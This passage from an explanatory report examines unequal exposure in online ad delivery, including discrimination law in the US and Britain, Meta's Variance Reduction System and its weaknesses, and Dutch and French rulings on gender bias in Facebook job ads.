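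A third view gives priority to people at risk, even if that means unequal treatment. A platform could reduce gambling ads for anyone who shows signs of a problem, but it would have to collect or infer very sensitive information to find them. Letting people opt out avoids this, though it helps only those who recognise the problem and act on it. *Profiling by Proxy* (Dent, 2025) explains that British law gives people an absolute right to stop companies using their data for direct marketing. Meta disputes that this right covers its ads. In March 2025, it settled the campaigner Tanya O'Carroll's case against it by agreeing to stop using her data for targeted advertising, and thousands of others in the UK have since asked for the same.

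Another argument, which Corpus and Koenecke attribute to Baumann and colleagues, is that equal exposure makes advertising less effective when groups respond to an ad at different rates, even if the platform's predictions are perfect. Suppose 100 men and 100 women could see an ad, 20 of the men and 10 of the women would click on it, and the budget covers 30 impressions. A system with perfect predictions shows the ad to those 30 people and gets 30 clicks. If it must show the ad to 15 men and 15 women, the advertiser gets 25 clicks for the same money, because five of the women will not click and five men who would have clicked do not see the ad.

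Whether that loss matters depends on what the clicks are worth. A shop selling fishing tackle has lost a sixth of its potential customers for no obvious public benefit. An employer might accept the same loss so that more women hear about a job, especially if women's lower click rate reflects their past exclusion from that kind of work. With gambling ads, some of the people who would have clicked are better off not doing so.

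### What discrimination law covers

Discrimination law settles some of these disputes, but only for certain traits and kinds of ads. In the United States, the main laws that affect ad delivery concern housing, jobs and credit. For housing, the protected traits are race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. Treating someone worse because of a protected trait is the clearest violation. A neutral rule can also be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough justification, as the Duke Power Company's diploma requirement did. In European and British law, this is *indirect discrimination*.

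A panel study that finds a gap in job ads could therefore support a legal complaint even if nobody intended the gap. The study would not be enough by itself, because a complainant would normally have to connect the gap to something the employer or platform did. The other side could then try to justify the gap, and the efficiency argument is one possible defence.

Gambling and political ads mostly fall outside this framework, partly because they do not offer a home, a job or a loan. The law is also better suited to people who miss out on something they wanted than to people who get too much of something harmful, though US courts have treated targeting racial minorities with predatory loans as discrimination.

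Discrimination law in Britain also covers only certain traits, which Dent lists as age, sex, race, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity and, at work only, being married or in a civil partnership. Schooling, income and unemployment are not on the list, so the gaps that most concern Chen and colleagues would be the hardest to challenge under a law like Britain's. The gender gap in alcohol ads, which concerns them least, does involve a protected trait.

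Other rules partly address unequal exposure. European data protection law restricts the use of data on political opinions, which limits how campaigns can find their audiences but does not guarantee any group a share of the ads. On gambling, a 2026 review by Marionneau and colleagues, as described by The Mental Elf, found a patchwork of permissions, restrictions and loopholes across 30 European countries. Australia relies largely on industry codes, enforced by the media regulator, that cover when gambling ads run and what they contain. Rules on timing or content do not stop a platform from showing an ad mainly to one group.

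### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The most ambitious attempt to correct skewed delivery, Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), came out of a housing case. The US Justice Department's complaint of June 2022, summarised in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits to decide who received housing ads. Meta settled within days, agreeing to stop using a tool that found audiences for housing ads and to build what became the VRS. In the settlement, which the Justice Department published, Meta made no admission, and the court did not decide whether its ad delivery had broken the law.

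While an ad runs, the VRS compares the demographic make-up of its impressions with that of the eligible audience and adjusts delivery to bring the two closer. The settlement's variance formula measures how closely they match. The system therefore enforces equal treatment within the audience the advertiser chose, not relative to the general population.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) says the company launched the system for US housing ads in early 2023 and that an independent reviewer confirmed in July that it met the agreed standards. Meta later extended it to job and credit ads.

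Meeting those standards does not necessarily give more people access to housing. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts*, Imana and colleagues identify several weaknesses in the settlement, including that it allows levelling down. Suppose men and women are equally represented in the eligible audience, and an ad for a flat reaches 600 men and 400 women, once each. Cutting the number of men to 400 would bring the variance to zero without showing the ad to any more women.

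The settlement counts impressions instead of people, so the variance can be zero even when twice as many men as women saw an ad for a flat, as long as each woman saw it twice as often as each man. Meta could also comply by applying the system only to small advertisers, which would leave the biggest campaigns as skewed as before.

When the researchers then tested the VRS with real ads, it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. This is a version of the efficiency argument in practice, and some of the loss falls on users who no longer see the ad.

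Advertisers outside housing, jobs and credit can volunteer for the VRS, but Corpus and Koenecke see little reason for them to do so, because it costs more and can't balance an audience by language or match a state's population. They report that in a comparison by Imana and colleagues, splitting the budget between separate campaigns for each group gave more control at a lower cost. US advertisers can't use that method to correct a skew in housing, job or credit ads, because platforms prevent deliberate exclusion by barring them from targeting those ads by demographic group.

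According to the Justice Department, court oversight of the VRS was to run through 27 June 2026. Corpus and Koenecke, whose paper appeared at a conference that week, still describe the system as operating, but its status since then is unclear. The Fair Housing Act still applies, so Meta would risk a new case if it dropped the system and the old skews returned. However, the settlement's regular outside reviews were tied to the oversight period.

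### European rulings on job ads

Two European equality bodies have gone further than the American settlement by finding that Meta's delivery of job ads discriminates. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender when showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. MediaLaws reports that the Clara Wichmann Foundation, a women's rights group, and the campaign organisation Global Witness sought the decision.

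*Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) describes the ruling that Facebook's algorithm reinforced stereotypes by mainly showing "typically female professions" to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to prevent this. The finding was of indirect discrimination, so it did not require proof that anyone at Meta meant to keep women away from other jobs. The suggested remedy is close to the VRS, which Meta had already built for the United States.

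France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, also found that Facebook's system for showing job ads discriminates by gender. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* names Global Witness and two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, as the complainants. Neither body can force Meta to change its system, and Meta has rejected the French decision.
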